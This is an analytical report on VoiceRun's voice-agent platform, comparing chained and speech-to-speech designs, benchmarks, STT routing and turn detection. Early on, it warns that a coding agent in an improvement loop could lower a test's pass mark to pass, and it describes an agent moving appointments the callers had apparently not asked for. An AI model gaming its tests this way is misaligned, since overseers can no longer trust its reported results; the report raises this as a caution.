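The account also shows why somebody should supervise. The release at 8.26 pm let the voice agent change real appointments about 12 minutes before its first full simulated call. In the call that VoiceRun counts as the first success, a caller with a Thursday appointment asks for "sometime next week", and the agent moves it to the next day, Friday the 31st. In another, the caller asks whether there is anything on Monday, and the agent replies that the appointment is now on Monday at one. OpenAI's guide counts it as a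 failure if an agent books a table for someone who only asked about availability. VoiceRun seems to have published only excerpts, so the callers may have agreed to these times in parts it left out. But a judge that checked only whether the appointment had moved would pass both calls.

VoiceRun promises on its home page that its system improves "autonomously" by using live calls and human annotations to rebuild agents and fine-tune models. On its services page, dated 31 August 2026, the company lists this improvement loop as part of the platform, but also tells customers to validate their agents before and during use and holds them responsible for the results. The developer documentation covers the separate steps. It doesn't describe a process that turns a failed live call into a tested release without a person or a coding agent starting the work, so autonomous improvement remains a company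 claim.

Competitors are pursuing the same idea. On 1 September 2026, Coval and voice-agent maker Phonely announced a partnership to create "self-improving" agents by connecting Coval's evaluations to Phonely's language model (destinationCRM, *Coval Partners with Phonely for Self-Improving Agents*, 2026).

Any such loop optimizes for the judge's scores, even where the judge is wrong. On VoiceRun, the evaluators are files in the same project as the handler, so a coding agent trying to pass every test could lower the pass mark from 4 to 3 instead of fixing the bad code. A developer with little time to supervise should therefore review changes to the tests first, and keep some simulated callers where the coding agent can't edit them.

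## Chained models or one speech-to-speech model

VoiceRun's handler works with text, so the platform depends on the cascade. In the first half of 2026, its chief executive, Leonard, defended that design in *You Don't Actually Want Speech-to-Speech*. He argues that companies should keep building voice agents from separate models, even though demos of speech-to-speech models sound more natural. The essay is undated, but it was online by 1 June, and VoiceRun lists it as newer than the January launch coverage and the VentureFizz podcast.

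Leonard writes that he once expected speech-to-speech models to take over and changed his mind after building agents for real use. He makes four claims:

- What impresses people in the demos is the turn-taking, which a cascade can copy.
- A well-designed cascade is fast.
- The text between the models lets a company check, control and record what the agent says.
- Separate models are cheaper to run and easier to replace.

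He would leave speech-to-speech models to creative work, companions and consumer products "where feel matters more than reliability".

### Turn-taking and tone of voice

To copy the turn-taking, Leonard recommends an end-of-turn detector that considers the caller's words as well as the silence. He says all speech-to-speech products have one but only some cascades do, although several STT vendors sell them and Pipecat offers one for free. If he is right, a company could get most of the demo's appeal by adding a better detector to its cascade.

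A single speech-to-speech model can still rely on silence to detect the end of a turn. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, so a short pause or background noise could trigger a reply. GPT-Live, which replaced it in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning that it listens while it speaks. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, stay quiet, interrupt or use a tool.

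*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) gives the engineers' case for this design. In earlier systems, a very small model had to guess when the user had finished speaking, and the large model could start only after that guess. GPT-Live has no separate end-of-speech detector in the audio path. It processes speech as it arrives, so it can work on a reply while still listening.

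A cascade can copy part of this by starting the LLM early and discarding the result if the caller keeps talking. But it would struggle to say "mm-hmm" at the right moment while someone spells a long surname, because a handler like VoiceRun's receives the text only after the turn ends. Leonard's claim is therefore stronger against the speech-to-speech models of early 2026 than against full-duplex ones.

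Transcription also loses tone of voice. Pappas (2026), who supports cascades, concedes in *Beat the Black Box* that it discards a customer's frustration, hesitation and the clipped tone of someone about to escalate a complaint. Leonard would run a cheaper model that detects emotion in the audio and passes its result to the LLM. That should work for obvious anger, which the agent can treat as a reason to transfer the call. It helps less when tone changes the meaning of a sentence. "Seven's fine" can be a happy answer or a reluctant one, and a label such as "neutral" gives the LLM no reason to offer 7:30 instead. This loss matters less to a restaurant than to a company that handles complaints.

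### Replies recorded in advance

Leonard accepts that a basic cascade can take two to four seconds to reply. His main remedy is to prepare the agent's most common replies, such as greetings, confirmations and clarifying questions, before the call. The programmer lists them, and a TTS model produces the audio once. During the call, ordinary code compares the transcript with a list of expected answers. If it finds a match, the platform plays the stored recording without running the LLM or the TTS model. Anything else goes to the LLM.

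The code also needs to know which question the caller is answering, because "yes" may accept a set menu or cancel a booking. A VoiceRun handler could keep the name of the last question in its session data and look up the two together:

```python
RECORDINGS = {
    ("set_menu", "yes"): "set_menu_agreed.wav",
    ("set_menu", "no"): "offer_earlier_time.wav",
    ("anything_else", "no"): "goodbye.wav",
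}

answer = transcript.lower().strip(" .,!?")
recording = RECORDINGS.get((last_question, answer))
```

If `recording` is empty, the handler sends the transcript to the LLM.

Leonard says this skips the LLM "up to 85% of the time" in some uses. That is a maximum, and he does not name the deployments, so a typical agent may skip the LLM far less often.

The latency budget for a phone call gives a rough estimate of how much time recorded replies save. An ordinary LLM reply took 1.17 seconds. If looking up the recording takes no time, a recorded reply still needs 0.65 seconds: 0.30 of silence, 0.12 for speech-to-text and 0.23 for the phone network. If a share *p* of replies are recorded, the average wait is 0.65*p* + 1.17(1 − *p*) seconds.

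| Share of replies recorded | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 s |
| 20% | 1.07 s |
| 50% | 0.91 s |
| 85% | 0.73 s |

At Leonard's best figure, the average falls by 38%. He says recorded replies are so fast that a company may want to add a pause, but callers on a phone line already hear a pause of about two-thirds of a second. He also promises replies in under a second when the LLM runs. The budget meets that target, at 0.94 seconds, only if the phone network is excluded.

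An average also hides the slow replies. If the remaining 15% all needed the booking system and took two seconds each, the average would still be only 0.85 seconds, even though those were the replies the caller had rung up to hear.

#### Where matching fails

Suppose the agent asks, "I have Tuesday at seven. Shall I book it?" The programmer could accept only an answer that is exactly "yes", or accept any answer whose transcript contains those letters.

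| The caller says | Whole answer must be "yes" | "yes" may appear anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Books Tuesday | Books Tuesday |
| "Yes, but not Tuesday" | Asks the LLM | Books Tuesday by mistake |
| "That works" | Asks the LLM | Asks the LLM |
| "Yesterday you said eight" | Asks the LLM | Books Tuesday by mistake |
| "Yes", then a pause, "but not Tuesday" | Books Tuesday by mistake | Books Tuesday by mistake |

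Matching the whole answer is safer, and a missed match only results in the usual wait. The programmer can add "yep" and "that works" to the list after finding them in transcripts.

The pause in the last row is harder to handle because "yes" is a complete answer, so even a good detector would probably end the turn there. A recorded reply also leaves the caller less time to continue before the agent speaks. The agent could repeat the details and book the table only if the caller raised no objection.

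Replies that contain details also require many recordings. To confirm a party of one to twelve at any of 20 times, a restaurant must record 240 versions of one sentence. Adding 60 possible dates brings the total to 14,400, and at that point it makes more sense to run the TTS model or join shorter recordings together.

The method suits calls in which the agent asks most of the questions from a fixed list, as in lead qualification. It would help little when a caller describes storm damage to an insurer, because nobody could list the likely answers in advance.

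### How the designs compare in tests

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on the same simulated calls. Seven were cascades, three were speech-to-speech models, and two were half-cascades, in which one model takes in audio and writes a text reply for a separate TTS model to speak. The researchers work at ServiceNow, a business software company.

The benchmark has 213 scenarios about airline changes, healthcare staff administration and IT support. A program plays the caller, with a goal, a personality and rules for each choice it may face. The agent uses simulated tools, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. It discards and repeats calls in which the simulated caller departs from its instructions. This happened in 12% of trials in a check of four systems. Each agent attempted each scenario five times.

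An agent passes the accuracy test if it leaves the database in exactly the right state, stays faithful to the company's policies and the tools' results, and pronounces codes, dates and amounts correctly. It passes the experience test if it times its replies well, moves the call forward and keeps its answers short. LLM judges grade the parts that a fixed rule can't, and they agreed with human linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with one another.

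The table shows all three speech-to-speech models, the two half-cascades and three of the cascades. The last two columns are average scores from 0 to 1.

| System | Design | Tasks completed | Passed on accuracy | Faithfulness | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3, GPT-5.4, Sonic 3 | Cascade | 61% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Scribe, Gemini 3 Flash, Conversational v3 | Cascade | 74% | 49% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
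| Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B, Voxtral | Cascade | 42% | 21% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Half-cascade | 67% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Ultravox Realtime | Half-cascade | 47% | 27% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech-to-speech | 74% | 47% | 0.36 | 0.82–0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech-to-speech | 47% | 29% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | Speech-to-speech | 35% | 16% | 0.13 | 0.82–0.83 |

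The best agents of each design were about equally accurate, but the speech-to-speech models had much better timing. GPT-Realtime-1.5 met the test's standard for experience in 57% of calls. The cascade with GPT-5.4, the most accurate agent in the test, did so in fewer than 1%.

The cascades lost mostly because they replied slowly, not because they had worse end-of-turn detectors. Six of the seven ran on Pipecat, whose default detector uses an AI model to predict the end of a turn, as Leonard recommends, while the two GPT-Realtime models relied on silence. The three most accurate cascades took over five seconds on average when a reply needed a tool. Two others took less than 2.7 seconds but completed fewer tasks. These companies' engineers would have to choose between a capable LLM and a quick one.

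Leonard can fairly object that the test did not include his kind of cascade. Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings and left out several common ways to save time, such as speaking before a tool call and preparing replies in advance, so their results apply to an ordinary cascade. Leonard's claim that a well-designed cascade can keep up is still plausible, but no published measurement of a VoiceRun agent supports it.

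#### Reliability, accents and noise

Leonard recommends the cascade for reliability, but EVA-Bench offers little support for this. It estimates the chance that an agent would pass the same scenario five times in a row. An agent that passed four of its five attempts, for instance, gets 0.8⁵, or 33%. On accuracy, the average estimate across all scenarios was 28% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, 27% for the cascade with Gemini 3 Flash and 22% for the one with GPT-5.4, too low for any of these agents to safely change airline bookings without supervision.

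Cascades' performance also dropped more on difficult audio. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and the maker of the speech-to-speech model Nova Sonic, argues that every step of a cascade can introduce errors. If STT gets 90% of booking codes right and the LLM acts correctly on 95% of those, the agent succeeds on about 86% of calls, before counting any TTS errors.

The benchmark's results fit that argument. Cascades that correctly transcribed fewer than 70% of names, codes and other key details completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others. With a French-accented caller, the cascades' completion rate fell by ten points on average, while no speech-to-speech model's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. The accent and café noise together lowered the cascades' scores by 19 points and the speech-to-speech models' scores by no more than five. The test used only one accented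 voice, so some of the effect may come from that voice rather than the accent.

Many of the cascades also failed to respond to very short answers and to words that callers spelled out. Missing short answers is a problem for Leonard's main method of speeding up responses, which works best when the caller just says "yes". A company that relies on recorded replies should test short answers over a real phone line.

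Both half-cascades had poor timing, and the one with Gemini 3 Flash was the slowest of all 12 agents to take its turn. Two examples are too few to dismiss the design, which should have some advantages of both chained and speech-to-speech models, because the first model hears the caller's tone and code can still check the written reply.

Other benchmarks from 2026 are less useful for choosing between the two designs. Bogavelli and colleagues say that *τ-Voice* runs live simulated calls with tools but supports only speech-to-speech models. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* uses recordings of real people and covers both designs, but each test lasts a single turn.

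### Tools, checks and records

Gradium, which sells speech models, says the cascade was still the most common design in live use in 2026, largely because tool use is a solved problem in text. Leonard says speech-to-speech models are "still way behind" at tool use. That was already doubtful when the essay came out, because GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed as many tasks in EVA-Bench as the best cascade. EVA-Bench counted a task as complete only if the agent made exactly the right changes with its tools.

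OpenAI's models have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (7 May 2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2, which can call several tools at once and tell the caller what it is checking. Developers can choose among its five levels of reasoning. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, the model ranked first for spoken output on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests how well voice models follow instructions over several turns.

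GPT-Live-1, a voice model that OpenAI opened to developers in September, passes hard questions and tool calls to a text model and keeps talking while it waits. The text model can come from another company. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on Tau3, a benchmark that includes spoken customer service tasks for airlines, shops and telecom companies. It also beat GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench, which covers pauses and interruptions. Version 1.1 followed in November and is better at recognising letters and digits, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report.

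Leonard's claim about tools no longer holds for the best speech-to-speech models. But GPT-Live supports part of his argument, since OpenAI gave the difficult work to a model that reads and writes text.

#### What code can still control

Leonard writes that he knows of no way to "apply logical code" to a speech-to-speech model, and that a company therefore loses its guardrails. This is wrong about the agent's actions, because the customer's own program still carries out each tool call. The restaurant could put its set-menu rule inside the `reserve` function, which would then reject a bad booking whichever model requested it.

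His case is much stronger on the agent's words. In a cascade, code can check and change a sentence before it is turned into audio. An application built on GPT-Live can check the text model's answer, but the voice model may change the wording when it speaks. OpenAI's safeguards in ChatGPT can steer the model towards a safer reply or end the conversation while the model is speaking, but the user may already have heard the start of an unsafe reply. A developer could hold back the audio until a check had finished, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that made the model attractive.

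When a bank must read out a legal notice, the exact wording matters. A prepared recording is the safest choice because someone can listen to it before any customer does.

Following policies is harder, and the cascades did better at it. Their average faithfulness score in EVA-Bench was 0.48, twice the speech-to-speech models' 0.24. The share of calls in which the judges found policy violations was about 25 percentage points higher for the speech-to-speech models. Part of that difference may arise because an agent that gets further through a call has more chances to break a rule. The choice of LLM also matters a lot, since the cascades' scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. A full-duplex model with a strong text model behind it might close the gap, but Tau3's measure of task success isn't enough to show whether it would.

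#### Records of a call

Leonard also says text gives healthcare, finance and insurance companies an audit log "for free". GPT-Live-1 supplies transcripts and the text of its replies too, so a company can keep a written record with either design.

The cascade's record is more useful for explaining a mistake. If a caller asks for a table for four, the agent books one for five, and the transcript contains "five", the company knows that the STT model misheard. With a speech-to-speech model, the transcript may say "four" even though the model acted on "five", because the model works from the audio rather than the transcript. Full-duplex speech is also harder to transcribe in order. Uberti and Malkani describe a server that has to infer who is speaking when voices overlap, and that revises the latest messages until it has enough evidence. GPT-Live's requests to its text model leave a clearer record,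 at least for the parts of the call that needed that model.

### Cost and replacing one part at a time

Leonard expects the cascade's advantage to grow because a company can change its STT model one month and its LLM the next. Gradium similarly argues that LLMs improve faster than speech models, and that changing the reasoning inside a speech-to-speech model means retraining it.

That describes GPT-Realtime better than GPT-Live, whose customers choose the text model. OpenAI suggests a small model for scheduling and order updates and Astra for complicated problems. The voice model is still a single component that only OpenAI can change, so a company unhappy with how it recognizes surnames can't put a different STT model in front of it.

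Leonard gives no cost figures. His recorded replies save money because they avoid the LLM and TTS, though STT and the phone line run for the whole call. GPT-Live-1 has a fixed price per minute for the voice model, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Live 1* says the company bills the text model and tools separately. A business using a speech-to-speech agent therefore still pays for speech when the caller only says "yes".

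The cascade requires more code to coordinate its parts. In OpenAI's September announcement, Tony Stoyanov, the technology chief of a company whose agents talk to patients, said that moving from a cascade to GPT-Live-1 had removed 23,000 lines of code and made the code base 80% simpler. A VoiceRun customer would eliminate less code, because VoiceRun already runs the orchestration layer.

### Which calls suit which design

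The evidence for Leonard's view is strongest for calls with a fixed list of questions and calls where a company must control the exact words. A lead qualification agent like Tivly's could use recorded replies for much of the conversation, and a bank could approve every sentence in advance. Both would still need good transcription, especially for customers with strong accents.

His argument is weaker for restaurants, although they were among VoiceRun's first uses. Restaurant callers change their minds, talk over the agent and call from noisy streets, and full-duplex models handle these conditions well. Yelp now uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, an agent that takes reservations and food orders. Yelp's technology chief, Alex Levy, said the agent had better turn-taking and accuracy than the previous design and was handling calls better. He gave no figures, and his statement appears in OpenAI's own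 announcement.

Levy also said that callers had begun to speak in fuller, more natural sentences. If that becomes common, recorded replies will be less useful, because an answer like "Yes, but could we sit outside if it's dry?" will rarely match a list of expected answers.

VoiceRun could keep its handler and still use such a model. GPT-Live-1 can mark the ends of turns and supply the caller's words as text, the main contents of a text event. VoiceRun could let the voice model manage the conversation and call the customer's code for bookings and rules. But the handler would have less control over each spoken sentence, and the voice model would do some of the timing work that companies now pay VoiceRun for.

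## VoiceRun's own speech recognition and router, August 2026

Around June 2026, VoiceRun called its platform "an orchestrator rather than a model vendor". Customers could choose among nine speech-to-text (STT) models, all from other companies. In August, VoiceRun released its own STT model and the STT Router, a service that connects a voice agent to VoiceRun's model or to those of eleven other providers.

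### Why VoiceRun added a model

The main reason, according to VoiceRun's *Beyond audio in, text out* (2026), was poor transcription of Cantonese phone calls. One caller gave the surname Wong, and the transcript read "I'll sing Wang." Another said "seven o'clock", and the transcript showed it in Thai script. A third asked for a party of four, and the transcript contained a similar-sounding phrase meaning "all around".

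VoiceRun was sending these calls to a hosted model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. The service accepted context words, which are hints about the vocabulary to expect, only before the audio started, and it closed the connection if VoiceRun sent new ones later. The agent therefore could not pass on that it had just asked how many people were coming.

Qwen had also published Qwen3-ASR, a related family of models that anyone may download and run. (ASR, automatic speech recognition, is another name for STT.) *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented the family in January, and Qwen lists support for 30 languages and 22 Chinese dialects. VoiceRun put the larger version, with 1.7 billion parameters, on its own servers and changed the surrounding software to accept new context words at every turn. The model transcribed all three Cantonese recordings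 correctly when VoiceRun replayed them.

Before moving live calls, VoiceRun compared the two systems on 400 recordings per language, played through a simulated phone line. Its own server had an English error rate of 4.79%, against 6.85% for the hosted service. The Mandarin and Cantonese results were too close to show which system was more accurate. VoiceRun attributes the English gap to the way Qwen ran its service, since the underlying models were much the same.

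A second test isolated the effect of the context words. On a set of difficult clips, the error rate fell from 6.60% to 5.33% with relevant words, but was 6.73% with unrelated words. The size of the gain is uncertain because only six clips improved. The evidence that relevant words help is stronger, because no clips got worse and all six changes would go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time.

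Cost was another motive. VoiceRun says a suitable graphics processor rents for $500 to $700 a month, regardless of how many calls it handles. At the $0.0065 a minute that VoiceRun lists for Deepgram's Flux model, $600 buys about 92,000 minutes, enough for roughly two simultaneous calls running around the clock for a month. A busy platform would quickly exceed that, though the comparison leaves out the engineers' time.

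VoiceRun also reports that one processor handled 512 simultaneous streams, but at that load the final transcript arrived two seconds after the caller stopped speaking, which is too slow for conversation. With 32 streams, the delay was 433 ms. Qwen's hosted service took 357 ms with 32 streams but completed 29 of them.

Competitors were already removing part of VoiceRun's advantage. In July, Deepgram began letting developers change Flux's keywords during a session, though not those of its Nova-3 model. At the end of that month, Qwen released a hosted model that accepts context, and by October its successor had a technical report (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*).

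### One connection to many providers

Each speech-to-text (STT) provider has its own login, message format and way of marking the end of a turn, so a company that changes providers normally has to rewrite the part of its agent that connects to them. With the Router, the company's program opens one connection to VoiceRun, names a model and streams the audio. Transcripts come back in the same format whichever model produced them, so the company can switch models by changing a name in the settings. This makes it easy for a restaurant, for example, to play the same recorded calls through five models and compare the results.

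The idea was not new. VoiceRun's transcription service already offered nine outside models through one connection, although its documentation has no list of fallback models. The phone carrier Telnyx also sells access to several speech-to-text (STT) engines under almost the same name, *Real-time STT Router*.

Audio sent through the Router makes an extra stop before it reaches the speech recognition provider. In September, VoiceRun sent the same 3.8-second recording to three providers directly and through the Router, 100 times each. VoiceRun's *Realtime STT Router for voice agents* reports that, between the eastern and central United States, the Router added a median delay to the final transcript of 5 ms for Cartesia, 62 ms for Inworld and 75 ms for Deepgram. Even 75 ms is small compared with the 1.17 seconds for an ordinary reply in the latency budget for a phone call. These are medians, so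 the Router may add more delay to the slowest responses.

### When a provider fails during a call

A program can give the Router up to five fallback models, in order of preference. In the sample from VoiceRun's announcement, VoiceRun's model fails while a caller is asking for a table, and Deepgram's Nova-3 takes over:

1. The connection to VoiceRun's model breaks. The Router counts a failed connection, a rejected login or a fatal error from the provider as a failure.
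2. The Router discards any unfinished text from the failed model but keeps the caller's audio since the last turn ended. In this case that is 2.4 seconds, and the maximum is eight.
3. It connects to Nova-3, the next model on the list.
4. It replays the 2.4 seconds into Nova-3, then carries on with the live audio. The program receives a message with the names of both models and the amount of audio replayed.
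5. Nova-3 returns "I'd like a table for four", the turn ends, and the agent can answer. The program's connection to VoiceRun stays open throughout.

The caller may notice only a longer pause, but VoiceRun has not published how long a switch takes. According to VoiceRun's *Message Reference*, the program gets an error if more than eight seconds of audio builds up while it waits.

The eight-second limit can also cut off the start of a long turn. If the provider fails 11 seconds into a caller's complaint, the next model receives only the last eight seconds. A programmer could recover the beginning by saving the partial transcripts as they arrive.

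The Router switches only when a provider clearly fails. It does not switch when a model stays connected but returns nonsense, so it would have let the Thai transcript through. It also does not switch when the customer's settings are invalid or the customer has run out of VoiceRun credit. Customers reach every model through VoiceRun's own service, so an outage there would probably cut off all of them at once.

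The fallback model also ignores any settings it does not support, which keeps the call going but can change how the agent behaves. For instance, Nova-3 cannot use VoiceRun's end-of-turn score and by default waits for 300 ms of silence instead. An agent that had been giving callers time to finish an address could start cutting them off after the switch.

#### Failover in an ordinary VoiceRun agent

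An agent deployed on VoiceRun's own platform, such as the restaurant's booking handler, has a simpler arrangement. VoiceRun documents it separately from the Router:

| | STT Router | Agent deployed on VoiceRun |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback models | Up to five, in order | One |
| Automatic switches in a session | Can continue down the list | At most one |
| Eligible models | Any except the first model | Only those from a different provider |
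| Replay of the caller's audio | Up to eight seconds | None documented |

The rule about providers is easy to break by accident. If the programmer chooses OpenAI's larger transcription model and names the smaller one as its fallback, VoiceRun skips the fallback without a warning, and the session stays on the failing model. The same thing happens if the programmer names no fallback, because the platform's default fallback is the smaller model.

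Around June, VoiceRun advertised "automatic fallback chains" for its agents, but its documentation describes only one fallback, so an agent has no protection if the second provider also fails. A customer who needs more than one fallback would have to connect its own software to the Router.

### Settings that change with each turn

VoiceRun's model lets a program change the context words, the language and the end-of-turn settings between turns without reconnecting. The announcement demonstrates this with a sample restaurant booking:

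| Point in the call | What the program changes | What the caller then says |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Context about reservations, party size and high chairs; English and Spanish allowed | Asks for a table for four tonight |
| The agent has offered three times | Context: 6:30, 6:45 and 7:00 | "Six forty-five works." |
| The agent needs a name | Context: a name, spelled letter by letter | Gives the name Maria and spells it |
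| The caller has switched to Spanish to ask for a high chair | Language fixed to Spanish | Hesitates, then changes the time to seven |
| The agent reads back the booking | Context in Spanish: Friday, 7:00, four people, María, high chair | Confirms |

The context words help most when the model has to choose between similar sounds. With the three times in its context, the model is less likely to turn "six forty-five" into "six for five". But someone has to write the code that sends the right words after every question. Even in VoiceRun's sample, the hint about spelling a name stays while the caller asks for a high chair and changes the time. Stale hints probably do little harm, since unrelated words barely affected the error rate in VoiceRun's test.

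VoiceRun allows its agents no more than two name hints per turn because it found that long lists of possible names made the model output names that nobody had said.

#### Keeping the model to the right language

Qwen3-ASR identifies the language of a turn before it writes the transcript, so a wrong guess ruins the transcript. VoiceRun first tried to block unwanted languages one by one. In a stress test meant to leave only Thai, the model chose "Cape Verdean", which VoiceRun had not thought to block. VoiceRun then switched to listing the languages the model may use. If the model still picks another, VoiceRun transcribes the turn again in an allowed language, which takes about 0.3 seconds.

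A restaurant with Spanish-speaking callers has to add Spanish to the language list, because VoiceRun's documented default covers only English, Mandarin and Cantonese. If the program sets the language to one outside the list, VoiceRun returns a translation instead of a transcript.

#### Invented speech

A speech-to-text model given strong hints may output them when nobody has spoken. After the agent offers 6:30, 6:45 and 7:00, the model could transcribe a cough as "6:45 PM", and the agent might book that time. VoiceRun says its software removes these echoed hints, keeps real speech and returns an empty turn if nothing remains. Echoes are hard to tell from real speech because a caller who accepts a time will often repeat the hint word for word. VoiceRun has published no error rates for the filter.

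In the announcement, VoiceRun also tells customers to adjust this protection as the conversation changes. But the live controls in its *Realtime WebSocket* cover only context, language and end-of-turn settings, so the filter appears to work automatically.

### Deciding that the caller has finished

Early in August, VoiceRun still described end-of-turn detection that considers the caller's words as its next project. By the time it announced the model, later that month, the feature was part of it. Three values control the timing, and the announcement's sample program sets them as follows:

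- The silence floor is 200 ms. The detector does nothing until the caller has been quiet for that long.
- The acceptance score is 0.5. After the floor, a second model estimates from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the caller has finished, and a score of at least 0.5 ends the turn.
- The hard limit is 600 ms. After that much silence, the turn ends whatever the score.

Suppose the caller says "six forty-five" and the detector gives it a score of 0.9 (an assumed figure, like the other scores here). The turn ends at 200 ms plus the time needed to calculate the score. VoiceRun says the total is usually 250 to 400 ms.

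The detector might score "My address is…" at 0.1, so it keeps waiting. If the caller continues after 400 ms, the address becomes part of the same turn. If she takes a full second to remember the postcode, the turn ends at 600 ms and the agent receives only "my address is". It may then ask her to repeat herself just as she starts speaking again.

Raising any of the three values reduces such interruptions but slows replies. The table below shows the average wait after a *finished* answer, assuming that 10% of finished answers wrongly score below 0.5 and 30% below 0.8. It excludes the time taken to calculate the score.

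| Settings | Average wait | What the change improves |
|---|---|---|
| As in the announcement | 240 ms | |
| Silence floor raised to 400 ms | 420 ms | Fewer turns end in short pauses, such as those between digits |
| Acceptance score raised to 0.8 | 320 ms | The detector accepts fewer half-finished sentences |
| Hard limit raised to 2,500 ms | 430 ms | Callers get time to remember an address |

Raising the silence floor has the biggest drawback because it delays every reply. With a higher limit, replies to 90% of finished answers are as quick as before, but there is a wait of two and a half seconds after the other 10%.

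A program can avoid most of this cost by raising the limit only when it asks a difficult question. Before asking for an address, it could send:

```json
{
  "type": "session.update",
  "context": "street, house number, postcode",
  "eot_timeout_ms": 2500
}
```

It would return the limit to 600 ms once it had the address. The acceptance score can also differ by language, and the sample program sets it to 0.6 for Spanish.

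#### Provider, Silero and Smart Turn

An agent deployed on VoiceRun can use any of three turn-taking modes, if its STT model supports them:

| Mode | What ends the turn | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The STT provider's own detector; for VoiceRun's model, the three values above | Models with a good detector of their own |
| Silero | A fixed silence, 300 ms by default, measured by the small VAD model Silero | Short answers, such as "yes" or a time |
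| Smart Turn | Silero and a separate end-of-turn model, which first checks after 0.4 seconds of silence | Longer answers, with an STT model that has no good detector |

Silero is the easiest to predict, but it treats a complete answer like "six forty-five" the same as an unfinished one like "my address is…". Smart Turn can wait longer after an unfinished sentence, with later limits of three and five seconds. Only five of the 15 STT models in VoiceRun's list support it, and Deepgram's Flux models allow only provider mode.

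The Router adds two more ways to end a turn. The customer's program can end each turn itself, or a language-based detector can compare the caller's words with the agent's last question. By default, the detector ends a turn after about a quarter of a second if the answer seems complete, 0.9 seconds if it gets no usable score, and 2.2 seconds if the answer seems unfinished.

Leonard recommends detectors that consider the words, but VoiceRun's console selects Silero for the company's own model. For a released agent, VoiceRun uses provider mode if the configuration file omits the mode, and a hard limit of 3,000 ms, instead of the console's 600 ms, if it omits the limit. Once released, an agent that seemed quick in the console could therefore leave some callers waiting for three seconds.

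The defaults may conflict. An agent with no STT settings gets Nova-3 in provider mode, but according to one passage of the documentation, Nova-3 produces turns only with Silero or Smart Turn. That passage may be out of date, because another describes Nova-3's own silence detection in provider mode. A programmer would do best to set every value explicitly.

### The accuracy test of 19 August

VoiceRun tested its model with the public datasets and scoring code of the Open ASR Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of speech-to-text models. The main measure is word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.

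Suppose a caller says "book a table for four at seven" and the transcript reads "book table for five at seven". The model has deleted "a" and replaced "four" with "five", which is two errors in seven words, or a WER of 28.6%. WER counts both errors equally, even though the missing "a" is harmless and the wrong number spoils the booking.

VoiceRun ran all seven English test sets through its live service:

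| Test set | Kind of speech | WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Audiobooks, clear recordings | 1.25% |
| SPGISpeech | Companies' earnings calls | 2.58% |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Audiobooks, harder recordings | 2.90% |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 2.93% |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts and online videos | 7.21% |
| AMI | Meetings | 8.37% |
| Earnings22 | Earnings calls with varied accents | 9.86% |

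The seven figures average 5.01%, as VoiceRun reports, but the first four sets average 2.4% and the last three 8.5%. A caller who is thinking aloud probably speaks more like the people in the last three.

VoiceRun ran the test itself, though it calls the result "independently measured". Outsiders can check the result with the same scoring code. The company also reports an average of 5.02% across Spanish, German, Italian, French and Portuguese.

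VoiceRun's model was not on the leaderboard, but the company compared its result with the entries of 20 August and said it would have ranked 15th. The models ahead of it had word error rates of 4.43% to 4.98%. The best would make about one fewer mistake than VoiceRun's in every 170 words, a difference few callers would notice.

The 14th entry is Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the larger of the open models that VoiceRun built on. Its error rate of 4.98% means three fewer errors per 10,000 words than VoiceRun's version. VoiceRun says it "hardened" its version on real phone lines, accents and background noise, but has not described how, and on 5 August it still listed fine-tuning as future work. The test provides no evidence that VoiceRun's work made the model more accurate on ordinary recordings.

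Matching the original was still something of an achievement, because VoiceRun's service transcribes speech as it arrives, while the leaderboard's Qwen entry probably had each complete recording. Streaming can reduce accuracy a lot. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 21.01% in tests that fed it audio in pieces of only 160 ms, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Report 5.76% Error Score for Confucius4-R2T2* (2026). VoiceRun's task was easier than that because it works with pieces of about a second.

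#### What the score leaves out

VoiceRun calls 5.01% "the floor, not the ceiling", because it ran the test without context words. Its earlier experiment suggests that relevant words would help. But the test also left out phone-line audio, which would probably worsen the result. The test sets, which *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes, contain no customer service calls. VoiceRun's August comparison with Qwen's hosted service did simulate a phone line, but the speakers were reading sentences aloud.

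The test doesn't cover turn-taking either. In its own buying advice, VoiceRun tells developers to measure the time to the first usable text, the time to the final transcript and how often the system ends a turn too early. A WER of 5.01% measures none of these, so a model could transcribe "my address is" perfectly and still cut the caller off before they give the address.

Another weakness of public test sets is that models can score higher by learning patterns specific to a benchmark without getting better at the underlying task, as Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird warned in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* two days after VoiceRun's test. This could affect any entry on the leaderboard, including the Qwen model behind VoiceRun's.

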